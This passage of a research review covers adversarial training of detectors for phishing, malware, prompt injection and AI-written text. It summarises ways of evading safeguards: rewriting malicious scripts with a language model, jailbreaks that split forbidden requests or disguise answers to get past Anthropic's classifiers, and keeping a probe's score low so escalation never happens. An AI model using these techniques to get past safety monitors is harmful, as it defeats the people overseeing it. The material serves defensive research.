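| Not hardened | Rewritten | 350 | 9,990 | 3.4% |
| Hardened | Rewritten | 750 | 19,980 | 3.6% |

If every attacker rewrites their messages, the hardened filter catches 400 more attacks but raises 9,990 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra attack caught. If only one attacker in ten does, it catches 40 more, with about 250 extra false alarms for each. Checking the extra alarms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Hardening can therefore be worthwhile for a bank that faces determined attackers but wasteful for an office that mostly gets ordinary phishing.

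The false-positive rate could realistically double, since it more than doubled for both OUTFOX's detector and LADE once they received evasions as examples. But it doesn't have to, because Pahwa and colleagues' guard refused hardly any more safe prompts after co-training. The defender can also raise the hardened filter's threshold until it again flags 1% of legitimate mail. The filter will then miss some of the rewrites it had learned to catch, but any it still catches beyond the original 350 come without extra false alarms.

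The harm from each false alarm depends on what the system does next. If a detector discards a whole document because of one suspicious sentence, the user loses everything else in it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives the example of a 50-page financial report. An attacker who wants to keep the report from being read could exploit this by planting an obvious injection for the detector to catch.

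False alarms can also accumulate within one task. If an agent reads 20 documents and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. At 2%, the chance is about 33%. A small rise in the false-positive rate can therefore spoil many long tasks, which may partly explain why CAD's strongest settings left agents unable to finish most of their work on AgentDyn.

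### Harmless text that resembles an attack

PIDS-Bench, the benchmark by Shire and Kim, uses 1,472 harmless prompts about security to measure how often detectors flag such prompts by mistake. Of these, 872 came from public collections, and Shire and Kim wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. In a typical example, the user asks why a certain phrase would be risky in a legal research tool. Two people independently judged whether the prompts in a sample of 200 were harmless, and they agreed on 199.

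The benchmark also has 405 injections disguised by changes to individual characters, such as look-alike letters. All the attacks are static. These are the results with every probabilistic detector's threshold at 0.5:

| Detector | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Trained by Shire and Kim on injections* | | |
| Word-based logistic regression | 3.5% | 40.9% |
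| DistilBERT | 1.2% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 1.3% | 38.3% |
| *Existing injection detectors* | | |
| ProtectAI | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 3.0% | 80.4% |
| *Broader safety classifiers* | | |
| PromptGuard 2 | 67.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51.6% | 18.0% |

The detectors that caught nearly all the disguised attacks also flagged the most harmless prompts. Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections is responsible, but the two safety classifiers may flag fewer harmless prompts simply because they flag less of everything. ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI were also both trained on injections, yet one flagged 22% of the harmless prompts and the other 80%.

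PIDS-Bench also can't show whether *adversarial* training causes the over-flagging. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the same kinds of character disguise that the benchmark uses, which helps explain why they missed so few attacks, but there are no matching versions trained without the disguises. DARWIN provides more direct evidence, because its guard flagged far more everyday questions when Qi and colleagues left disguised harmless prompts out of its training. Training on evasions can therefore cause severe over-flagging if the defender doesn't balance them with harmless text in the same style.

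Hand-built detectors also have this problem. Shire and Kim's set of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of ordinary injections but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts. The rules were simple and untuned, so a maintained set might do better. But words such as "disregard" and "system prompt" appear in both attacks and discussions of attacks, so a rule that matches those words flags both.

The DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts was only 1.2%. Even so, Shire and Kim calculated that the share of its alarms that were correct would fall from 89.3% if one input in ten were an attack to 7.0% if one in a thousand were. Raising the threshold would not clear most of the harmless security prompts it flagged. In one training run, 32.1% of harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9. Across five runs, the lowest false-positive rate it could reach on the public prompts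 while still performing well on the main test averaged 22.6%.

Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security language to the training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from the public collections. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on their own prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to the rates on the public prompts.

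Hardened detectors show the same weakness against unfamiliar attacks. A detector learns to pass the harmless text and catch the evasions it trained on, but neither ability reliably extends to text from another source. A defender should therefore measure false alarms on real traffic, because harmless examples written by the people who wrote the training set could make the problem look solved.

Some false positives may be unavoidable for a detector that reads text without its context. Nasr and colleagues argue that many of the successful injections in their tests look harmless out of context, so detectors could not flag them without also producing significantly more false positives.

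### What it costs to produce training evasions

Papers usually report hardware and numbers of examples rather than money. Training the detector itself takes fairly little computing power. Shire and Kim trained theirs on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. RedVisor used four to train a module with about 70 million parameters on data built from about 52,000 ordinary instructions.

Labels can be cheap too. RedVisor trains on written explanations of each injection. These would be expensive to collect from people, but a program produced them by filling in templates, using simple grammatical analysis to extract the requested action from the injected command. The paper reports that more complex extraction methods, such as using a language model, made no significant difference.

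Checking that the evasions still work is harder to avoid. In Biswas's experiment, 90 of the 91 chosen versions got past Prompt-Guard-2, but only 14 of those worked on the test model. A defender who added all 90 to the training data as attacks would be including 76 that had failed. Some of those might work on another model, and many of the originals had never worked either. At that rate, collecting 1,000 working evasions would take about 26,000 paraphrases and 6,500 chosen versions, each of which would have to be tried on the target. When rewritten attacks stop working, this hampers the attacker but also makes good training data harder for the defender to collect.

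Searching for strong attacks throughout training takes far more computation. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent's own model, not a separate detector, against injections chosen as the best of 240 attempts. Each attempt uses one model to write the injection, the agent's model to respond and a judge to score the result. If each makes one call per attempt, a training example takes 720 calls. On AgentDojo, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against the resulting model when the attacker had 800 tries, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability.

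The SecPO team released the injections so that other developers can train on them without repeating the search. In the team's tests, this training cut attack success by a factor of at least 2.5. Sharing evasions this way could make hardening affordable for small developers, but a shared set isn't tailored to each new model's weaknesses, and attackers can download it too.

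## What has been seen in deployed detectors?

Two companies have published results for detectors that they trained on model-written attacks and deployed. Palo Alto Networks' detector caught more real phishing scripts after this training. Anthropic's classifiers withstood most, but not all, of the people who tried to break them for prize money. Nearly all the figures come from the companies.

### Palo Alto Networks' phishing-script detector

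Many phishing pages use JavaScript programs to send stolen passwords to attackers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, detects these programs with a neural network that analyzes their code. *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, a December 2024 post by the company's research team, Unit 42, describes how the team attacked this detector with a language model and then retrained it.

The attack used score-guided rewriting. To check that each rewrite still worked, a program simulated the script's possible execution paths and listed the script's actions, such as redirecting the visitor or contacting another site. The team discarded any rewrite whose behaviour differed from the original's. This is a better check than asking a language model whether two texts mean the same thing, although it covers only behaviour that the simulator can reproduce. Across a few hundred malicious scripts, the rewriting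 changed the detector's verdict to harmless 88% of the time.

In one example, the team rewrote a script that steals login details. Thirteen scanners had flagged the original on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many companies' scanners. Three rewriting steps lowered the Palo Alto Networks detector's score from almost 1 to less than 0.01. No scanner on VirusTotal flagged the final version, even four days later.

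Unit 42 takes this as evidence that the evasion transfers to other companies' detectors. But a trivial edit might also have removed some of the 13 detections, because a scanner that recognises a known file by an exact match will miss any altered copy. The post doesn't include a comparison with trivial edits. It reports significant reductions in detections for the other scripts but gives no numbers.

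The team also compared the language model's rewrites with the output of a popular obfuscation tool, a program that makes code hard to read. The tool changes code in predictable ways that a defender can learn to recognise, and it made the scripts look much more random. The language model's rewrites were closer to the originals in randomness, so a detector that looks for unusually random code would be less likely to flag them.

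### Why the test on later scripts matters

The team made 10,000 rewrites of real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and added the rewrites to the detector's training data. After retraining, its detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%.

This improvement is stronger evidence than a high detection rate on held-out rewrites, which a detector could achieve by learning patterns typical of the language model. Those patterns would help little in detecting scripts that real attackers wrote later, mostly without that model. Splitting the data by date also keeps rewrites of test scripts out of the training set. The improvement therefore suggests that the detector became less sensitive to superficial changes in general, which is also Unit 42's explanation.

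The size of the improvement is unclear because the post doesn't say whether the 10% increase is relative or in percentage points. If the detector had caught 70% of the later scripts before retraining, it could have caught either 77% or 80% afterward. The post also gives no false-positive rate, so retraining may have made the detector flag more scripts of every kind.

The test on later scripts was also a static attack, because the people who wrote them couldn't have adapted to a detector that didn't exist yet. The 88% evasion rate applies to the detector before retraining. Unit 42 reports no new attack on the retrained version, although it already had the program to run one, and no replication by outside researchers. All the figures come from the vendor, which sells the detector as part of a web-filtering service. The deployed version was trained on tens of thousands of rewrites, more than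 in the experiment, so its performance could differ.

Unit 42 provides some evidence about real attackers. In November 2024, the retrained detector caught three phishing pages whose scripts had not yet appeared on VirusTotal. The scripts closely resembled older ones, with changes such as new variable names, added comments and slightly different functions. One was similar to a script from May 2022 but sent out the stolen passwords in a new way. These cases show that real attackers alter old scripts, but Unit 42 doesn't say that these attackers used language models. People can make such changes by hand or with older tools.

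### Preparing for a new malware campaign

Palo Alto Networks had years of phishing scripts to rewrite, but a defender facing a new malware campaign may have only a handful of samples. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) presents a method for this situation and tests it on later samples of the same malware. The method creates artificial embeddings, rather than working malware, and trains the detector to classify them as malicious. It is a research method, not a deployed product, and it doesn't use a language model.

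The method starts from the embeddings of harmless programs. It chooses some that are close to the new malware and others at the edges of the harmless group, where disguised malware might appear. It then shifts each chosen embedding *g* towards the malware:

*m* = *g* + αΔ

Here *m* is the artificial malware embedding, Δ is the direction from harmless programs to the malware, and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. Phantomware computes Δ by subtracting the average harmless embedding from the average malware embedding and giving more weight to the numbers that best separate the two groups. Suppose one of those numbers averages 0.3 for harmless programs and 0.9 for the malware, and its weight is 0.5. Its entry in Δ is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3. If α is 0.5, a harmless program's value of 0.3 becomes 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is still closer to the harmless average than to the malware average.

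Artificial embeddings are already in the form the detector uses, so nobody has to check that a program still runs. However, as with other training on altered embeddings, an artificial embedding may not correspond to any real program.

Rullo tested the method with MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. For each of 57 malware families (groups of related programs), Rullo trained MalConv on five of the family's samples, along with malware from the other families and harmless programs, then tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. MalConv caught all ten in 34 of the 57 families.

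Rullo then retrained MalConv's final layer for each of those 23 families, using 50 artificial embeddings and about 2,000 real programs. Detection across all 57 families rose from 510 to 558 of 570 samples (89% to 98%). Within the 23 families, it rose from 170 to 218 of 230. Using 500 artificial embeddings did not help further.

The false-positive rate also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Rullo acknowledges this trade-off but does not compare the retrained detector with the original at an equal false-positive rate. Lowering MalConv's threshold might have caught many of the same 48 samples. The time split is also looser than Unit 42's because it applies only within each family, so MalConv could have trained on malware from other families that was newer than the test samples.

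To compare Phantomware with ordinary adversarial training, Rullo used 11 existing attack programs to make evasions from the same five samples per family, then retrained MalConv on them. Detection was about as good as with Phantomware except in five families, where Phantomware did better. Running all 11 programs took about 655 minutes per family, compared with roughly six for Phantomware.

In both cases, adding more examples helped less than adding different ones. MalConv initially caught one of the ten test samples from the Vflooder family. Training on five evasions from one attack program raised this to ten, while training on 49 from another raised it only to four. The more useful evasions were farther from the original samples in the detector's embedding space. This supports the idea that the evasions used for training need variety, although most of the detail comes from a single family.

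Rullo tested the Phantomware-trained detectors on 1,961 evasions made against the original MalConv, and the detectors caught 1,886 (96%). Rullo concludes that the method neutralises "adaptive adversarial threats", but these were transferred attacks, made without feedback from the retrained detectors.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested its detectors against people who could adapt. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe guard models that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier screens the user's request. Another repeatedly scores the answer as Claude writes it and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

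The training data start from a "constitution", a written list of allowed topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for every topic on the list. Other steps translate and paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of jailbreak methods. To limit false alarms, the classifiers also train on harmless requests.

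This is adversarial training in a fairly loose sense, because the attacks resemble evasions but Sharma and colleagues don't describe selecting them for getting past the current classifier. Detection generally improved as they added more kinds of rewriting. But they don't report a version trained without model-written jailbreaks, so it's unclear how much these contributed overall.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten questions, and they could see when the system blocked them. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website,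 which was too much for it to be deployed.

The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others elicited very long answers that happened to include many of the points the grader checked for. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answer, and a software error let through up to 128 more tokens.

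Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed topics. On automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The tests included methods absent from the training data, but all the attacks were static. The classifiers also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job, while refusing less and using less compute. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and increased compute by 23.7%.

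### What happened in the public test

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The test had eight questions, all on chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the method, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the test.

No participant got all eight questions answered in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. One of the most successful strategies was to disguise the answer so that the output classifier wouldn't recognise it.

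The result is much better than those of the injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, but the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic's participants had to get eight detailed answers with one method, while an injection succeeds if an agent carries out a single task. Anthropic points out that its demo was in some ways easier than a real attack, since an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could update them when someone found a weakness.

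### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless, or have Claude word its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. One classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer, so neither examined the two together.

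These disguises got past the classifiers but made Claude less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but 32% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the large difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce capability less.

The first improvement was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was the existing input classifier, used on the whole exchange without special training. Successful attacks per query fell by about half. Most of this improvement therefore came from giving the detector more to read rather than from training it on new evasions, though some may have come from checking answers with a larger model than before.

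The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the original system. To reduce this, the next version used a small classifier to screen everything and sent only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers that Claude has already computed while reading and writing. If *a* is the list of those numbers at some point in the text, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

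*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are learned weights and σ turns any number into a probability. This takes very little computation because Claude produces *a* anyway.

If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier scores it too, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores before converting the result to a probability, with 55% of the weight on the probe. If an attacker lowers the larger classifier's score to −2 but the probe still gives 4, the combined score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 2 = 1.3, still above a threshold of 0. In tests on earlier jailbreak attempts, the predictions of the probe and the larger classifier were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked well. But if an attacker keeps the probe's score low enough, the exchange is never sent to the larger classifier.

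Anthropic ran a similar prize programme against each version. A high-risk attack here is one that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one did so for all eight:

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
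| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newer systems appear to be harder to break, but the counts of successful attacks are small. The final version had one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries. At the original system's rate it would have had about four, so the difference could partly be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests. The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

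The zeros in the table also depend on who was attacking. Experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. They report that about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. That is less than half the time participants spent on the 2025 public demo.

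Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary implies. The company reports an 87% drop, which compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase measured for the chemical-weapons classifiers in 2025. The drop is about 32% when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the original system in their own tests. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low for a detector that screens every query. It amounts to 500 refusals per million queries, some of which may have been correct.

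*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) later reported an automated bypass of the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries. After its 2025 demo, Anthropic had suggested that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. The red-teaming figures above don't measure how much protection this would add, because participants could keep trying after being blocked.

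## Is there a limit to how robust a detector can become?

There is a limit, and it is lower for some attacks than for others. A machine-written essay could in principle match what a person would have written word for word, and then no training would help a detector recognise it. Phishing, malware and prompt injections have to do something harmful, which often makes them differ from harmless content in a way the attacker can't remove. The detector still has to be able to pick up that difference.

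### A ceiling for AI-text detectors

In 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on how well any AI-text detector can rank machine texts above human ones, as measured by its AUROC. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between machine and human writing. To find the TV, take any set of texts and compare the probability that a machine text belongs to it with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest gap that any set gives. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. The limit is

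AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from the set of texts that a detector flags at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the probability that a machine text belongs to this set, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a human text does, so the gap between the two rates can't exceed TV. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The highest curve possible under this limit starts at a true-positive rate of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The region above it is a triangle of area (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from the total area of 1 gives the formula.

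If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, while guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could then catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

A detector can reach this ceiling exactly in a hypothetical case. Suppose a fifth of machine texts contain a phrase no person would write, a fifth of human texts contain a phrase no model would write, and the rest are indistinguishable. Given one text from each source, the detector can tell them apart if either contains its telltale phrase, which happens in 36% of pairs. It has to guess in the other 64% and is right half the time, so it ranks 68% of pairs correctly.

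Adversarial training could teach a detector to find more of the telltale phrases, but the detector still can't find phrases that a text doesn't contain. The proof covers every possible way of scoring a text, so it also applies to adversarially trained detectors. If a paraphraser brings machine writing closer to human writing, the best performance any detector can achieve falls.

Language models choose words with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. In theory, a detector could recognise text produced this way, which would make TV almost 1, and the limit would then barely constrain the detector. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that no practical detector could do this without the generator's secret starting value, and they prove nearly the same limit for detectors that run in a reasonable time. A developer can raise the TV by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical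 pattern in the model's choice of words, but paraphrasing can weaken the pattern.

### How low is the ceiling?

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing, because there are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models will imitate a given body of human writing more closely, and they tested this in two ways. They first trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could compute TV exactly. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text, after sorting all tokens into five groups and keeping only the group labels. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew.

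This is fairly weak evidence about current chatbots. Sorting tokens into groups can hide differences between two sources but can't create them, so the true TV for GPT-2 may be much higher than the estimate. Neither experiment included a model trained to evade a detector.

The total variation distance (TV) between human and model text also depends on which writers and which model are compared. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that schoolchildren, novelists and scientists writing in a second language produce different distributions of text, and that a model's output changes with its version and instructions. Detectors built for essays from one standardised exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, but seven general detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. If a model's writing closely resembles that of one group,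 any detector must either miss much of the model's text or wrongly flag much of the group's.

The bound proves only that detection would fail if machine writing became close enough to human writing. It doesn't prove that AI text is undetectable or soon will be, though people often read it that way. A detector can also fail while machine and human writing still differ. StealthRL, the paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning, lowered the AUROC of the detector Binoculars to 0.055. Reversing Binoculars' scores would have given an AUROC of 0.945, which is possible only if the TV is at least 0.67, so StealthRL's rewrites still differed considerably from the human texts in the test.

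### When the detector has more than one text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text from the same source. A social media company, for example, can examine all the posts from an account. If the posts are independent and there are *n* of them, the distance between the two sources can grow to as much as

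1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ

With a TV of 0.2 and ten posts, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the AUROC ceiling rises from 0.68 to 0.99. The ceiling rises because a single machine text has an 80% chance of containing none of the telltale phrases, while ten together have only an 11% chance.

That is the best case. Suppose instead that the sources differ only in one habit, such as ending with a summary, which appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones. The TV is again 0.2, but a detector that looks for the habit has an AUROC of only 0.60 with one text. Counting the texts that show the habit raises the AUROC to 0.81 with ten texts and 0.98 with fifty. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the TV would quadruple it. But if the sources differ at all, enough independent texts will separate them.

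In one experiment, giving a simple word-based classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. The second text probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because if 0.73 had been the best possible result with one text, a second could have raised it to about 0.96 at most, and usually to much less. In another experiment, paraphrasing reduced detection performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect. The paraphraser received no feedback from the detector.

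The reply assumes that the detector can group an attacker's texts together and that the attacker keeps using the same source. An attacker who posts once from each of ten accounts may prevent the grouping, so the detector has to judge each post separately, with a ceiling of 0.68. If the attacker personally writes half the posts, chosen at random, the TV for each post falls to 0.1 and the ceiling for ten posts drops to 0.94. The detector would then need about four times as many posts as before.

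Sadasivan and colleagues also object that sentences in a document are rarely independent and that a teacher can't ask for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues do extend their result to related texts, but the more strongly each text depends on earlier ones, the more texts a detector needs. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* that how much text a detector can collect from one source depends on the application. The two results are compatible, as Schnell also says. Together they make reliable detection more plausible for a bot account that posts often than for a single essay.

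### Attacks that have to do something

The bound applies to any two kinds of input, including phishing and legitimate email, but how far an attacker can lower the TV depends on which kinds are compared. A model-written essay doesn't need to contain anything that human essays lack, so an attacker can bring the TV as close to zero as their model allows. A phishing email has to lead the victim to the attacker, which limits how closely it can resemble legitimate email.

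Suppose that every working attack must have a certain property, and that a share *r* of harmless inputs also have it. A detector that checks only for this property catches every attack with a false-positive rate of *r*, so

TV ≥ 1 − *r*

If an attack needs a property that 2% of legitimate emails have, rewriting cannot lower the total variation distance (TV) between attack emails and legitimate ones below 0.98 without breaking the attack. Nobody has identified such a property for AI text.

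A detector can use a difference between malicious and genuine messages only if that difference is visible in its input. A bank's real emails may also ask customers to log in, and a language model can copy their wording exactly. But attackers can't copy the bank's own web address unless they have taken over a genuine account or website. A filter that reads only the wording may therefore have a low limit to its robustness, while one that also checks where the link leads has a much higher limit.

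Detecting prompt injection depends even more on what information the detector receives. The same instruction can be legitimate for one user and an attack on another, so a detector given only the instruction can't distinguish the two cases, however many rewrites it has trained on. Giving the detector the user's request and the surrounding text, as Liu and colleagues did with CAD, can raise the limit on its robustness.

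Malware usually differs from harmless software, but the difference may be hard to find. An encrypted program can reveal very little about its behaviour until it runs. A large total variation distance between malware and harmless software then doesn't help a detector that examines only the file, just as a large distance between pseudorandom and truly random numbers doesn't help a detector that lacks the generator's secret starting value. Running the program in a test environment gives the detector more evidence. Even then, the same action can be harmful or harmless, since both ransomware and backup software may encrypt a user's files.

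### Features an attacker can't remove

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for properties of this kind in malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the attack. For example, a PDF that attacks through a script needs the parts of the file that hold and start the script, but it doesn't need to leave the author's name blank, even if most malicious PDFs do.

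One of the detectors studied, SL2013, uses 6,087 features, each recording whether a particular path occurs in the file's structure. An algorithm identified eight of these as conserved. Only three of the eight features that a standard statistical method selected as most useful were conserved, and a detector built on those eight was easy to evade. Ordinary training data show which features accompany malware, but not which ones the attacker needs. Attackers may have left many of the most telling features in place only because they had no reason to remove them.

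They then attacked several detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF. EvadeML uses the detector's scores to choose promising versions and runs each one to check that it is still malicious. The table covers SL2013 and Hidost, a later version of it. The figures are the share of 100 malicious PDFs for which EvadeML failed to find an evasion:

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
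|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 16% | 2% |
| EvadeML's own evasions | 96% | 98% |
| Artificial evasions, with any feature open to change | 62% | 70% |
| Artificial evasions, with conserved features held fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Artificial evasions, with only JavaScript features held fixed | 100% | 53% |

The artificial evasions were altered lists of features rather than working PDFs. Holding a few features fixed made them much better for training, because the detector no longer trained on attacks that couldn't exist. In the last row, the fixed features are the ones an expert would naturally choose. They worked better than the algorithm's choice for SL2013 but much worse for Hidost, so expert judgement was useful but unreliable.

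The advantage was clearer against other attacks. MalGAN, which adds features until a file looks harmless, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time but never evaded the detectors trained with conserved features held fixed. The test was incomplete because MalGAN changed only the feature lists, but Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily add the corresponding objects to a real PDF.

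The same study provides evidence against replacing machine learning with a short list of hand-written rules. A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of 4%. Tong and colleagues also attacked another detector by writing important tags in an equivalent notation that its software didn't recognise. The version of that detector that relied only on conserved features caught none of these attacks, while the version that used all the features, and had trained with the conserved ones held fixed, still stopped 98%.

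A hand-chosen feature can therefore outlast a learned one if the attack needs it and the software recognises every form it can take. The feature must also be rare in harmless inputs, or useful in combination with other features. Tong and colleagues suggest links and attachments as possible conserved features in spam, but plenty of legitimate email contains both. A learned feature that meets the same conditions should last just as long, but a person choosing features by hand may know what an attack needs before any attacker has tried to do without it.

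None of these attackers used a language model. A better rewriting model would let an attacker try more ways to disguise a conserved feature, but the attack would still need that feature. The model might also help the attacker find a different attack that doesn't need it. In the PDF data, for example, 14% of the malicious files contained no JavaScript.

### Choosing a detector before the attacker replies

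In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled evasion as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and looked for the classifier that performs best against the adversary's best strategy. In their spam experiments, this classifier could greatly outperform one trained in the usual way.

Tong and colleagues use a version called a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a detector first and the attacker then chooses the best reply to it. If *S*(*d*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against detector *d*, and the defender simply wants to keep that rate low, the defender should choose the *d* that minimises

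max *S*(*d*, *a*) over every attack *a* available to the attacker

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the maximum is over every attack the attacker could make, including those the defender's search never finds.

The table below gives invented figures for the share of phishing emails that get past each filter and still work. All three filters have the same false-positive rate.

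| Filter | Yesterday's emails | Rewrites by the defender's model | Attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old phishing | 3% | 55% | 70% |
| The same filter, hardened on the rewrites | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| Hand-written checks of links and senders | 12% | 12% | 25% |

The ordinary filter does best on yesterday's emails, and the hardened filter does best on model-written rewrites. Against an attacker who adapts to the defense, the hand-written checks do best, although they do worst on yesterday's emails. If the attacker's best response to those checks succeeded 50% of the time instead of 25%, the hardened filter would be the right choice against that attacker, but neither of the first two columns would show the change.

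In the PDF experiments, for example, SL2013 did better against EvadeML after training on EvadeML's own evasions (96%) than after training with conserved features held fixed (87%). A defender who tested only with EvadeML would have chosen the first method, which left most of the detectors defenceless against MalGAN.

The game also makes assumptions about the attacker. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised the earlier work for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. An attacker who can only send a filter a limited number of queries may never find the best reply, so the last column can overstate the danger. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, add that an attacker faces a tradeoff in adapting to the classifier. For example, if a disguise makes phishing less persuasive, the best reply may be a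 weaker disguise that more filters catch.

The attacker moves second but doesn't always win. In the invented table, the hand-written checks stop three-quarters of attacks even after the best reply, and the defender can later retrain or replace the filter, which starts another round. The harder problem is filling in the last column, because a tester can measure only the replies they find. If a weak search found a reply to the hardened filter that worked 15% of the time but missed one that worked 40% of the time, the defender would wrongly choose the hardened filter.
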